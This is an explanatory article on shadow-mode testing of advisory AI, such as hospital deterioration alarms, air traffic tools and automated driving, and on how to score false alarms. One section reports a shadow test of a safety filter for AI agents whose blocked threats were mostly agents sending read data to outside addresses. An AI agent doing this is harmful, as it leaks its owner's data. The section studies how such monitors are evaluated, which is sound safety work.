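# Shadow-Mode Testing of Advisory AI: Finding False Alarms and Unsafe Suggestions Before Anyone Relies on Them

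## What is shadow-mode testing, and what comes before and after it?

Shadow-mode testing tries out an AI system in the place where people are meant to use it, before anyone relies on it. The system receives the live data it would receive in service and produces alarms or suggestions, but the testers record these instead of showing them to the people who make the decisions. Afterwards the testers compare the record with what happened. Hospitals, air traffic services and developers of automated cars use the method.

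St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto tested a system called CHARTwatch in this way, as Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe in *From compute to care*. The hospital's general internal medicine ward has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour, CHARTwatch collects each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, and computes the risk that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care. When the system is in service, a high-risk score sends a message to the phones of the ward's doctors and charge nurse. From November 2019, the hospital ran the whole system on current patients without sending those messages.

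During the silent months, the team found faults mainly in the model's incoming data rather than its mathematics. The hospital was changing to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, so the team had to rescale the new values. The connections to the databases of medications and nurses' notes were unreliable, so the team dropped both sources, with no loss of performance. Then the ward became the hospital's main unit for COVID-19 patients, and the silent period lasted ten months instead of the planned four. In August 2020, two of the ward's seven medical teams began to receive the alarms. By 20 October, all the teams, the nurses and the palliative care service were using the system.

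CHARTwatch is an advisory system, which means it raises alarms or proposes actions and leaves the decision to a person. Until August 2020 it ran in shadow mode, processing live inputs while the testers recorded its outputs and withheld them from the people and machines that would act on them. During that time it had no operational authority, which is permission for a system's output to influence real decisions, even if only as advice. A doctor may ignore a message, but the message can still bring the doctor to the bedside, so an advisory system has operational authority as soon as someone switches its messages on. In Toronto, switching them on began human-in-the-loop use, in which a person sees each output and decides whether to act on it.

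### Where the practice comes from

Air traffic control included shadow mode in its test methods by the early 2000s. MAEVA, a project in the European Union's research programme for 1998 to 2002, wrote a handbook on how to validate new air traffic systems. The handbook mainly covers fast-time simulation, real-time simulation, shadow mode and operational trials, according to the project summary, *A Master ATM European Validation Plan*, on CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, developed the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM) with its research partners in 2004. E-OCVM took its general approach from the MAEVA handbook, according to the blog post *what is e ocvm* (2007).

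The term passed from there into SESAR, the EU programme to modernise air traffic management. One SESAR demonstration tested the exchange of flight data between control centres. CORDIS records that in the shadow-mode part, the centres had to process all the live radar, flight-plan and weather data "without direct impact on air traffic". Another project tested remote towers, from which controllers watch an airport through cameras instead of a window. Its *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy* uses the phrase "shadow passive mode" for a system that does not interfere and has no active part in managing the traffic. Working controllers staffed those exercises, and the results included their opinions. In aviation, then, somebody may well be looking at the output of a system in shadow mode, but that output must play no part in controlling the aircraft.

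ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022) notes that E-OCVM developed alongside better procedures and computer aids for people in their existing roles. The benefits of a learning system, by contrast, will vary after deployment with its time in service and the quality of its data, so a single successful exercise is weaker evidence for such a system than for those procedures and aids.

Showing by distance alone that an automated car is safe would take far more test driving than developers can afford, so engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt looked for evidence in ordinary traffic. They call their approach "Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation" (VAAFO) and the practice silent testing. A person drives while the automated driving software reads the car's sensors and works out what it would do, but its commands never reach the steering or the brakes. The doctoral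 thesis *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021) develops the approach, and *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) adds a method for assessing safety while the car is on the road. The software is built to drive rather than advise, but during silent testing it proposes actions that nobody carries out, and testers have to judge these much as they would judge advice.

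Medicine has the most names for shadow-mode testing. The usual one is "silent trial", which *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) defines as evaluating a model on patients in real time while the clinicians do not see its predictions. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. "Shadow mode" also appears, for instance in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays.

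Silent trials differ in practice as well as in name. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Those 75 differed widely in how they described silent trials and why they ran them. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical facts on the spot, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they did so. Medicine still had no formal guidelines for silent trials in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A team that reports running a silent trial may therefore have done anything from carefully comparing outputs with patients' outcomes to logging them for a few weeks.

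### What comes before and after

Teams usually test an advisory AI on stored data first, then in simulation, then in shadow mode, before moving to limited use by people and finally to wider use. Some fields skip stages, and a team that finds a fault goes back a step or two.

Testing starts with replay, which means running the system on stored past data, because this is cheap and puts nobody at risk. The Toronto team built CHARTwatch on admissions from 2011 to 2019. It set the alarm threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm, so that about 40% of the patients with an alarm would go on to deteriorate. Replay lets developers try many versions on identical cases, which no live test allows. But it doesn't reveal problems with how data arrive in live use. A laboratory result that reached the computer three hours late looks like any other in the archive, and a connection that fails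 now and then leaves no trace in data copied out later.

On live patients in the first five months of 2020, the 40% fell to 31%. The team had excluded very short and very long stays from the stored data but not from the live data, which may explain part of the drop. Kwong and colleagues saw a much larger drop with a kidney ultrasound model, which did no better than chance on its first live patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* attributes such drops to features of live data that an archive may lack: the actual mix of cases, the variation in how staff take images, and the habits of the clinic.

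Simulation puts the system into an artificial world that responds to what it does. Testers can stage a near-collision or let a controller follow a bad suggestion to its end, which they could never do with real aircraft. But the results are only as good as the model of the world. Even a simulation that runs in real time with real controllers is not shadow mode, because the traffic is not real. EUROCONTROL's *Simulation Hub for ATFCM Decision-support and Operational Workbench (SHADOW)* is a simulator of this kind, despite its acronym. Hospital testing often has no simulation stage. The six steps in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* go from stored data to data from other places and periods, then straight to a silent test.

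Shadow mode adds testing in the live setting. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's health, lists what a silent phase can test: whether the data are available and arrive in time, whether predicted risks match observed frequencies, and how many alarms the system would raise. The list does not include effects on people. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* says that a silent deployment in a laboratory can measure diagnostic accuracy but cannot directly establish that pathologists have less work or report sooner.

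People have to see the output for that, and the cautious course is to begin with a few of them. Software companies do something similar, called a canary release, when they give a new version to a small share of users. It is easy to confuse with shadow mode because both limit the damage a bad system can do. But a canary release lets the system influence real decisions for some people, while a shadow test can cover every patient on a ward without influencing any decisions. The difference mattered in the remote tower project because regulators might have to consent to a live trial, and airspace users would have to be told about it in advance.

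*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes that hospitals switch alarms on bed by bed or unit by unit, with an agreed response to each alarm and rules for stopping. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* reports a similar staged rollout in five American emergency departments, of a system that gave advice on admitting COVID-19 patients. The system began running hidden from clinicians on 25 November 2020 and became visible in one department after another between 8 December and 23 February 2021. It ran hidden for 13 days in the first department and 90 in the last. The team reported all its measures separately for the hidden and visible periods, so each hospital's results could be compared before and after clinicians saw the advice.

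Wider use can finally show whether patients do better with the system, provided there is a comparison group treated without it. But it also makes the system's accuracy harder to measure, because doctors who respond to an alarm may prevent the event it warned of, and a correct alarm then looks false in the record. Pou-Prom and colleagues raise a related concern about retraining CHARTwatch on data from after its launch, because by then its alarms have changed patients' care. Shadow mode is the last stage at which testers can compare a system's alarms with outcomes those alarms haven't affected.

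### False alarms and unsafe suggestions

An advisory system can be wrong about what is happening or about what to do. An alarm is false if the event it warns of does not occur within a stated time. A missed event is one for which the system raised no alarm. Both are errors of prediction, and testers can compare a prediction with what happened whether or not anyone acted on it.

The comparison still depends on which event the testers choose. During the silent months in Toronto, 17% of the hospital stays with an alarm ended in death or a transfer to intensive care. The figure rises to the 31% given above if transfers to the ward's own higher-care unit and to palliative care also count, so a good number of the same alarms change from false to true with the definition. Missed events were common too. Of the patients who died or went to intensive care, 52% had never got past medium risk, which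 doesn't trigger a phone message. A lower threshold would have caught more of these patients but produced more false alarms, and the clinicians had said they would accept about two false alarms for each true one.

A nuisance alarm is correct but tells the user nothing useful. Patients who have just come to the ward from intensive care are at high risk, but a critical care team is already following them, so CHARTwatch suppresses alarms about them for 24 hours. After any alarm, it also sends no more alarms about that patient for 48 hours. A few patients still set off so many alarms that in March 2022 the hospital capped the number at five per patient. Comparing alarms with outcomes would not have exposed this problem, because all these alarms can count as correct, so someone also has to ask what the doctor already knew.

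Suggestions are harder to judge because nobody follows them in shadow mode. A suggested action is unsafe if following it would probably have caused or risked harm. Suppose a system proposes half the usual dose of a drug, but the doctor, who never sees the proposal, gives the full dose and the patient recovers. The record shows only the result of the full dose. The disagreement doesn't prove the system wrong either, since the doctor may have chosen the worse treatment and been lucky.

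Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that a decision changed by AI is an intervention on the patient, and that measuring its effect means answering a causal question. They recommend silent trials, which show how a model behaves in conditions that differ from its training, and off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use past data to estimate what would have happened if decisions had been made differently. They add that off-policy estimates rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice. The outcome record is therefore seldom enough to judge a suggestion, and testers also need something else, such as a safety rule, a panel of experts or a simulation.

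One message can need both kinds of check. A CHARTwatch alarm identifies a patient at high risk and links to a protocol under which nurses should measure that patient's vital signs every four hours. The hospital's records show whether the patient later deteriorated, but they don't show whether measurements every four hours would have helped a patient who did not get them.

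## How is a shadow test set up so that its results can be trusted?

Comparing a hidden system's outputs with what happened makes sense only if the system did not influence events and did not change during the test. Most of the set-up is meant to ensure these two conditions.

### Copying the inputs and blocking the outputs

The testers first give the system its own copy of the live data, at the moment it would receive that data in service. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions. The model predicted each patient's length of stay on admission, and the hospital stored the prediction where clinicians couldn't see it. If the testers had instead run the model at the end of each month, it could have drawn on results that staff entered days after admission, and it would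 have looked better than it would be in real use.

Copying data for a shadow test can disrupt the work of the system's future users if it slows a database they depend on. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) considers AI that writes database queries for security analysts. Even though these queries only read data, they can slow systems down, run up costs and expose sensitive fields, so the paper proposes limits on the time span and number of rows, and a record of every query.

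To block the outputs, testers have to switch off messages and trace every other place the outputs could go, including worklists, dashboards, the patient's record and any report that copies from it. For example, the chest X-ray software that seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran in shadow mode can give each image a priority for reading without putting any mark on it. If that priority reached the worklist, a radiologist who found an X-ray at the top of the queue would in effect receive an alarm. People can also leak outputs, so in the kidney ultrasound trial, Kwong and colleagues had a separate research team record the predictions so that the clinicians deciding on surgery never handled them.

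If staff see the outputs during a shadow test, the system can look either worse or better than it is. A doctor who acts on a score may prevent the event it predicted, so a correct alarm is recorded as false. The same can happen once a system is in use, and *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "performative prediction". When testers compare the system with human judgement, a leak can make it look more accurate, because a cardiologist who has seen the software's reading of a heart trace may be more inclined to agree with it. *AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis* reports keeping its cardiologists unaware of the software's readings for this reason. Testers can't simply correct for a leak afterwards, because the two effects bias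 the results in opposite directions.

### Freezing the system and keeping the log

During the test, the developers should not change the model, the alarm threshold or the rules for repeated alarms. If they change any of these partway through, the totals will combine results from two different systems and can't be used to judge either one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an extreme example of this, in a test of a model meant to direct rental assistance to people at risk of homelessness. The team took its best model as of 1 September 2022, had it list the 100 people most at risk over the next 12 months, and waited for the year to pass.

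Kwong and colleagues chose their threshold before the test, aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because their clinicians thought a missed obstruction especially harmful. On the first live patients, the model flagged every kidney at that threshold, so its sensitivity (the share of obstructed kidneys it flagged) was 100% and its specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys it did not flag) was zero. The team repaired the model, retrained it with the data from the failed run and tested it on 202 new patients. They needed new patients because data used to repair a model can't also show that the repair worked.

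The same caution applies to thresholds. McCradden and colleagues list choosing thresholds as one use of a silent trial, which is reasonable if they are then tested on fresh data. The Manchester team used its shadow data to choose which of the software's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The 32 it chose would have prioritised about 22% of the X-rays referred by family doctors and caught 95.87% of the cancers in a separate set. Because the team had seen both sets when it chose, results on later X-rays may be somewhat worse. The pass marks should be frozen too. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) registered the pass marks for a monitor of AI agents before reading its shadow data.

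The log should record the inputs as the system received them, the output, the time of each, the version and any failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds how often the model is used on patients it was never built for. Testers tend to forget failures, because in a list of alarms a crashed system looks the same as one with nothing to report. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran software over scans from a British hospital to look for findings that the radiologists had missed. This was replay rather than shadow mode, but the problem is the same. The algorithm for blood clots in the lung processed only 2,131 of the 3,184 CT scans, and in a log of alarms alone, the other 1,053 would look like scans without a missed clot.

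The log should also record what staff decided, when they decided it, and what they knew at the time. An alarm that arrives an hour after the doctor has called intensive care will count as correct when checked against the patient's outcome, and reviewers can tell that it was useless only from the recorded times. For software agents, *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends keeping the same log format from the first hidden run through to full use, so that teams can compare the system's decisions across the stages.

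### What to compare the outputs with

Testers can compare the outputs with an existing tool, with what people decided, or with what later happened. The homelessness test compared its list of 100 people with both the existing process and later outcomes. Within the year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The list had little overlap with the people the existing process had selected. The team also points to people who hadn't asked for help, got no rental assistance and became homeless within the year. Without the outcomes, the small overlap would have looked like error, but the team also needed the comparison with the existing process to know whether caseworkers were already finding the same people.

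A later outcome is usually the best comparator, but some records that look like outcomes are really decisions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. They acknowledge that surgery also depends on patient preference, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. A model could therefore score well partly by predicting surgeons' habits.

The Manchester team ran its software on two months of X-rays, too short a time to follow the patients up, so it assumed that 1% of the 13,802 X-rays showed a detectable cancer. Assuming 0.5% or 2% instead moved the estimated specificity only between 78.73% and 79.87%, since nearly all the X-rays are free of cancer either way. The sensitivity estimate came from 1,282 older X-rays of patients with confirmed lung cancer, and the team had kept only those on which a radiologist had reported an abnormality. That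 selection suits software meant to decide which X-rays radiologists read first, but it means the evaluation can't show whether the software catches cancers that radiologists overlook.

The most convenient way to check the new system's answers is to compare them with those of an existing tool, which gives an immediate answer for every case. But this measures how closely the new system matches the old one, which the testers presumably hope to improve on.

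### Why a high agreement rate is weak evidence

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports a shadow test of Nous, a safety filter for AI agents. An agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an email, and Nous is built to block calls that would harm the organisation running the agent. It ran in shadow mode for more than 11 days beside an existing filter based on fixed rules. The two filters agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous would have blocked 157 calls that the rules allowed and that the paper counts as real threats. It would also have blocked 4 legitimate calls.

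The agreement rate would be the same if those numbers were swapped, with 4 threats caught and 157 legitimate calls blocked. A filter that blocked nothing would also have a high agreement rate, because it would agree with the rules on every call they pass. If the rules blocked fewer than 161 calls in that time, that filter would have scored higher than Nous.

Nearly all the information about safety is in the 161 disagreements, about half a percent of the calls. In each, Nous would have blocked a call that the rules let through, so the split into 157 good blocks and 4 bad ones depends entirely on the judgement of the first author, who had developed Nous. The first author checked the 157 by reading a sample drawn from different groups of cases, knowing Nous's verdict on each. Threats were also hard to tell apart from legitimate calls. Most of the threats in the sample involved an agent reading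 something and then sending it to an address outside the owner's trusted circle, and all 4 wrongful blocks followed the same pattern, except that the address was a legitimate internal one. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and ask readers to treat the results as observations of single cases. Since the review covered only a sample, there may be more wrongful blocks among the rest of the 157. After the test, Nous took over as the main filter, and the developers saw no new problems.

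The other 30,043 calls include all those that both filters passed, and comparing the two logs can't reveal whether any of them were harmful.

A study of routine brain scans, *Worthwhile or Not?*, gives an idea of what a check of the agreements can turn up. Expert readers found 71 possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. The original reports had missed 67 of them. The software found 63 of those 67, so 4 had escaped both. A review of disagreements alone would have found the 63 and none of the 4. (The experts thought 34 of the 63 unlikely to be real aneurysms, so it helps if reviewers record how sure they are.)

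The study by Bhatia and colleagues had this limit. Their radiologists checked only the 330 findings that the software flagged as missed, and confirmed 63. The paper concludes that the hospital's radiologists missed far less than the 3% to 5% usually estimated. But at the settings used, the software's sensitivity was only 50% to 65%, depending on the condition, so 63 is the minimum number of missed findings.

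### Planning the review

Reviewers should read every disagreement in which a mistake by either side could have caused serious harm. In the Nous test, they could easily have read all 161 disagreements. When a test produces thousands, they can read a sample of the minor ones. *VeriWeave Govern* warns that people who receive too many low-risk cases start to approve them mechanically, which is a good reason to sort disagreements by severity first.

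Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the agreements. If they read *n* of them and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The 30,043 agreements in the Nous test could still contain up to about 300 shared mistakes after a clean sample of 300, or about 30 after a clean sample of 3,000. Reading 3,000 calls is a lot of work, so it makes sense to draw extra cases from the riskiest groups, such as calls that send data out, and to weight the results so that these groups don't distort the total.

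The reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the AI. Bhatia's radiologists didn't know the patient or the original radiologist, but they saw only cases the software had flagged. Mixing agreements and disagreements removes that clue. Wording and layout also reveal the source. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* compared five language models after removing names, metadata and formatting and putting all the answers in one font, and no reviewer reported recognising a model.

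*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a design that would suit a shadow test well, though its cases came from stored data. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from one of two models or from what the real clinicians had done. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing. Asking for missing items lets reviewers catch omissions, which they couldn't do by only marking what was listed.

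*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* examined 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models, and only 41 explicitly reported hiding the source of the output from the evaluators.

Reviewers should be independent as well as blinded. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a commercial service in which a radiologist employed by the software's vendor first reviewed the discrepancies between the software and the reports. The hospitals' own radiologists then judged only the cases that the vendor's radiologist thought clinically relevant. This saves the hospitals time, but it lets the vendor's employee decide which cases their radiologists see. In a shadow test, someone with no stake in the result should do the first review, and a second reviewer should repeat part of the work. In *Safety of a large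 language model-based clinical decision support system*, a second panel member scored a random 10% of cases without seeing the first scores, which shows how much the result depends on who scored the cases.

The people who run the system also need to be blinded. In the protocol *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, the researchers who enter eye patients' data during the silent stage don't know the reference diagnosis. If they did, they might choose the picture that shows the disease best.

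### When the hidden system spots a danger

Suppose the software finds a blood clot in a patient's lung that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. The test requires researchers to withhold the finding, but the patient may need treatment today. When must researchers watch for harm and step in? In *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) raise the same question about studies that passively collect large amounts of data on their participants.

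An alarm alone is a poor reason to alert a patient's doctors, because the test exists to find out how often the alarms are right. Bhatia's software flagged 52 clots as missed and the radiologists confirmed 6, so passing on every alarm would have sent doctors after 46 unconfirmed clots. But once a qualified person has confirmed a clot on the scan, the testers know of a treatable danger that the patient's doctors don't know about, and protecting the test's statistics can't justify withholding the finding.

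Ethics committees have approved similar rules, though in studies that weren't strictly shadow tests. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, one scientist kept a key linking the anonymous scans to the patients. If both lead radiologists verified a significant missed finding, the hospital could notify the patient's clinical team. Gunning, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, plan to step in only when the software finds an "unequivocal" clot that seems unreported, and a thoracic radiologist then reviews the scan urgently. Their rule covers only patients whose radiologists can see the software's output, not the comparison group, whose scans come from the year before the software arrived. The study's ethics committee waived individual consent because a radiologist checks every output before it enters a report.

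The Manchester evaluation ran as a service evaluation, without formal ethics approval, and the team wrote that it posed no risk to patients. That is fair with regard to harm from the software's advice. But the team anonymised the data before analysing them, and testers who remove every link to the patients can no longer warn them. Even if testers keep a key that identifies the patients, a rule for warning them is of little use if nobody reads the log until the study ends. Someone would have to check the log at least daily for lung clots, but could check it less often for a slow-growing cancer.

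GEMINI, a Scottish breast-screening study, made the warning part of its design. It covered 10,889 women, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Of about 15,000 women who received a letter about the study, 124 opted out. One of the researchers told the Medical Independent that the software flagged about 1,000 additional cases, which human experts reviewed, calling back 55 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the main workflow, which included this extra reading, raised the cancer detection rate by 10.4% over routine screening.

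Any such rule distorts the results in more than one way. Treatment after a warning can make a correct alarm look false, as a leak does, and the alarms affected are the system's best, because only the clearest ones lead to a warning. The extra checks can also make the system's sensitivity look too high. If experts look again only at the cases it flagged, they confirm the dangers it found and never discover those that it and the staff both missed. Doctors who know that the testers will ring about a missed clot may also take the absence of a call as reassurance, and so behave differently towards patients nobody warned them about.

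Testers can limit the effect of warnings on the results by writing the rule for giving them before the test starts and having a reviewer record a judgement before anyone gives a warning. They then score the case on that judgement instead of the later outcome, keep it in the total, and report the results with and without such cases. The warning should include the confirmed finding but no other output from the system.

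Chislett and colleagues discuss a harder version of the problem, in which a hospital already uses a model but withholds its scores from some patients so that it can retrain the model on outcomes the scores haven't changed. Withholding scores is harder to defend there, because the hospital presumably adopted the model believing it helps. It also becomes harder to defend in a shadow test as good results accumulate, so the test plan should say when the testers will review the results and decide whether to keep withholding the scores.

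## How is an alarm shown to be false when nobody acted on it?

After a shadow test, the testers match the log of alarms against a separate record of what happened to decide which alarms were false. Because nobody received the alarms, they can't have changed the outcomes. But the same system can look excellent or nearly useless on the same data, depending on what the testers count as an event, how far ahead of it an alarm must come, and whether they count alarms, patients or predictions.

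### Matching alarms to events

Aircraft collisions are too rare to use for testing short-term conflict alert, the software that warns an air traffic controller when two aircraft are getting too close. Testers therefore judge its alerts against actual or potential breaches of the minimum distance between aircraft. EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for this software define a false alert as one that "does not correspond to a situation requiring particular attention or action", for instance because a radar reflection set it off. Somebody has to judge what the situation required. Hospitals mostly prefer an event they can look up, such as a death or a transfer to intensive care. That avoids the judgement, but a correct alarm can be counted as false when treatment prevents the event.

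Keidar and Yaniv (2025), in *The prophet's rite of passage*, propose basing the timing rules on the action that an alarm should trigger. They imagine a system that predicts cardiac arrests outside hospital and calls an ambulance. Suppose the crew needs eight minutes' notice to improve the patient's chances and then watches the patient for six hours. An arrest counts as caught if at least one alarm came between six hours and eight minutes before it. An alarm 20 seconds before the arrest is too late to help, but it doesn't send a crew out for nothing, so they would count it as neither true nor false. Two false alarms three hours apart count as one, because the crew is still with the patient when the second sounds.

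*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) applies a stricter rule. It uses stored data to test warnings of disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the hot plasma inside a fusion machine. It credits at most one true alarm per disruption and counts late alarms and repeats as false. Three well-timed alarms before one disruption would count as one true alarm and two false ones, whereas Keidar and Yaniv would record a caught event. The stricter rule makes sense if every repeat interrupts somebody.

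The window also needs an upper limit. If an alarm counts as true whenever the event follows within a month, a system can score well by raising alarms about everyone who is seriously ill. EUROCONTROL notes that an air traffic control service may also limit how early its alerts come, to reduce nuisance alerts. Many aircraft that seem to be converging several minutes ahead will turn or level off as planned.

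### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Matching sorts the cases into four groups: events with an alarm, events without one, event-free cases with an alarm, and event-free cases without one. Sensitivity is the share of events for which the system raised an alarm. Specificity is the share of event-free cases for which it raised no alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of event-free cases for which it did raise one, which equals one minus the specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that were followed by an event.

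A nurse whose phone buzzes wants to know the predictive value, which is the chance that this alarm is right. It depends on how common the event is as well as on the system:

predictive value = (sensitivity × event frequency) ÷ (sensitivity × event frequency + false-positive rate × (1 − event frequency))

Suppose a system with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate monitors 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the event. It raises alarms for 40 of the 50 patients with the event and 95 of the 950 without it, so 40 of 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. If only 1% of patients have the event, it raises 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, and about 7% are right. The system is just as good at telling patients apart, but there are now far more patients without the event for each patient who has it.

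Real results fit the formula closely. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, live and hidden in the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024. Epic is a medical records company. At one threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a false-positive rate of 19.3%. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the 198,494 hospital visits. The formula gives a predictive value of 11.4%, the same value the team measured.

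Some tests use equal numbers of cases with and without the event, which hides how many false alarms a system would raise when the event is rare. Keidar and Yaniv criticise this practice and give the rate of cardiac arrest outside hospital as about 55 per 100,000 people a year, or one arrest in about 660,000 person-days. A system that caught every arrest but raised a false alarm on 1% of days without one would produce more than 6,000 false alarms for each true one. In a test with equal numbers of days with and without an arrest, 99% of the same system's alarms would be right.

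Developers can raise the predictive value by making the system issue fewer alerts, but it will then miss more events. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a live test on 2,625 hospital patients. Of the model's red alerts, 60% were correct, but they caught only 14% of the deteriorations. NEWS2, a score that nurses calculate from vital signs, caught 38% at its usual high-risk threshold of 7, but only 16% of its alerts were correct.

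Specificity is a poor guide for a system that monitors patients continuously, because almost every moment is event-free. A system that makes a prediction every half hour can raise up to 48 false alarms a day about each patient. With a specificity of 99% per prediction, it would raise nearly 50 false alarms a day on a 100-bed unit. Testers therefore also report the alarm burden, usually as alarms per patient per day, and many systems have a refractory period after each alarm. CHARTwatch, for example, raises no further alarms about a patient for 48 hours.

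### Counting alarms or patients: the P-WIN trial

Many hospital studies count patients rather than individual alarms. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* sets out the usual scheme, in which a patient who deteriorates after one or more alarms is one true positive, and a patient who has alarms but never deteriorates is one false positive, however many alarms there were. *A framework to characterize the performance of early warning index alarm systems* mentions another shortcut, which is to count only the last warning before each event. Both methods leave out alarms that ward staff would receive if the system were live.

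A silent trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported results both per patient stay and per alarm. The PICU Warning Index (P-WIN) uses 550 items from a child's medical record to predict critical deterioration in the paediatric intensive care unit. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (*P-WIN deployment*, 2026) ran it live on 1,005 patients from 7 January to 7 April 2026. It made a prediction every 30 minutes, and the team stored the predictions on a research server, where clinicians didn't see them.

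The team counted four things as critical events: resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, connection to a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, an emergency injection of dilute adrenaline, and the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube that stayed in for at least 48 hours. Of the 363 such events, the team excluded 17 that happened in the first hour of a stay, since no alarm could have come an hour before them. It also excluded any event within 24 hours of an earlier one, so that a single crisis with several injections would not be counted repeatedly. That left 99 events in 62 patients.

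An event counted as caught if an alarm came between 1 and 24 hours before it. After each alarm, P-WIN raised no more alarms for that child for 12 hours. P-WIN caught 73% of the 99 events, and the unit's existing rule-based tool caught 39%. The twice-daily huddles, in which staff named the children at high risk during the next shift, caught 23%.

P-WIN also raised more alarms than the existing tool, which accounts for part of its lead. At a higher threshold, where its alarm burden matched the existing tool's, P-WIN still caught 61%. The comparison with the huddles is harder to interpret because the huddles were part of the children's care, while P-WIN was hidden. If staff named a child at a huddle and then prevented an arrest, that arrest never became one of the 99 events, so the list leans towards events the huddles missed. The huddles also looked only one shift ahead and served wider purposes,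 such as preparing for the risky removal of a breathing tube.

P-WIN's predictive value was 0.12 per admission but only 0.04 per alarm. The per-admission figure is the share of admissions with any alarm in which P-WIN caught the first event. It caught the first event in 36 admissions, which implies that about 300 of the 1,132 admissions had alarms. The per-alarm figure is the share of all alarms that were true.

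The figures differ because one child can set off many alarms. Suppose a child sets off an alarm every 12 hours for three days, with the last one 10 hours before a cardiac arrest. Only the last two alarms fall within the 24 hours before the arrest, so four of the six are false, but the admission counts as one success. A child who sets off alarms for three weeks and never deteriorates adds one failure to the count by admission and about 40 false alarms to the count by alarm. The figure of 0.12 is the share of flagged children who turn out to be in trouble. Staff who answered every alarm would find that 0.04 of them, or one in 25, were true.

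Some of the false alarms concerned children who later deteriorated. In 24 of the 62 admissions with an event, the first alarm came more than 24 hours before the first event, so the scoring rule counted it as false. P-WIN raised an alarm at least an hour before the first event in 41 admissions, but an alarm fell within the 24-hour window in only 36. In the other five, the child was flagged too early, so the record shows both false alarms and a missed event. Whether this scoring is fair depends on how staff are meant to respond. An alarm two days ahead doesn't help a team that needs to bring equipment to the bedside, but it might come at the best time to rethink the child's treatment.

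The early alarms also make the warning time look better than it was. P-WIN's earliest alarm within the window came a median of 15 hours before the event. But some children set off alarms about every 12 hours, as often as the refractory period allowed, throughout the three days before their first event. Such a child will always have an alarm in the window, and the earliest will come 12 to 24 hours before the event, even if the system cannot predict when the event will happen. Tweedy and colleagues therefore advise reading the warning time together with the number of alarms.

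### From an average to a day's alarms

The alarm burden in the Philadelphia trial was 0.21 alarms per patient-day. The team calculated a rate for each admission and averaged the rates, so a one-day stay counted as much as a two-month stay. The unit's daily total therefore can't be reliably estimated by multiplying 0.21 by its roughly 96 patients, which would give 20 alarms a day.

Averaging individual patients' alarm rates can be misleading. Suppose nine children each stay for one day and set off no alarms, and a tenth stays for 30 days and sets off one alarm a day. The average of the ten rates is 0.1 alarms per patient-day. But there were 30 alarms in 39 patient-days, or 0.77 per patient-day, which is nearly eight times as high. Patients with long stays take up most of the beds on any given day, so they largely determine how many alarms the staff will get.

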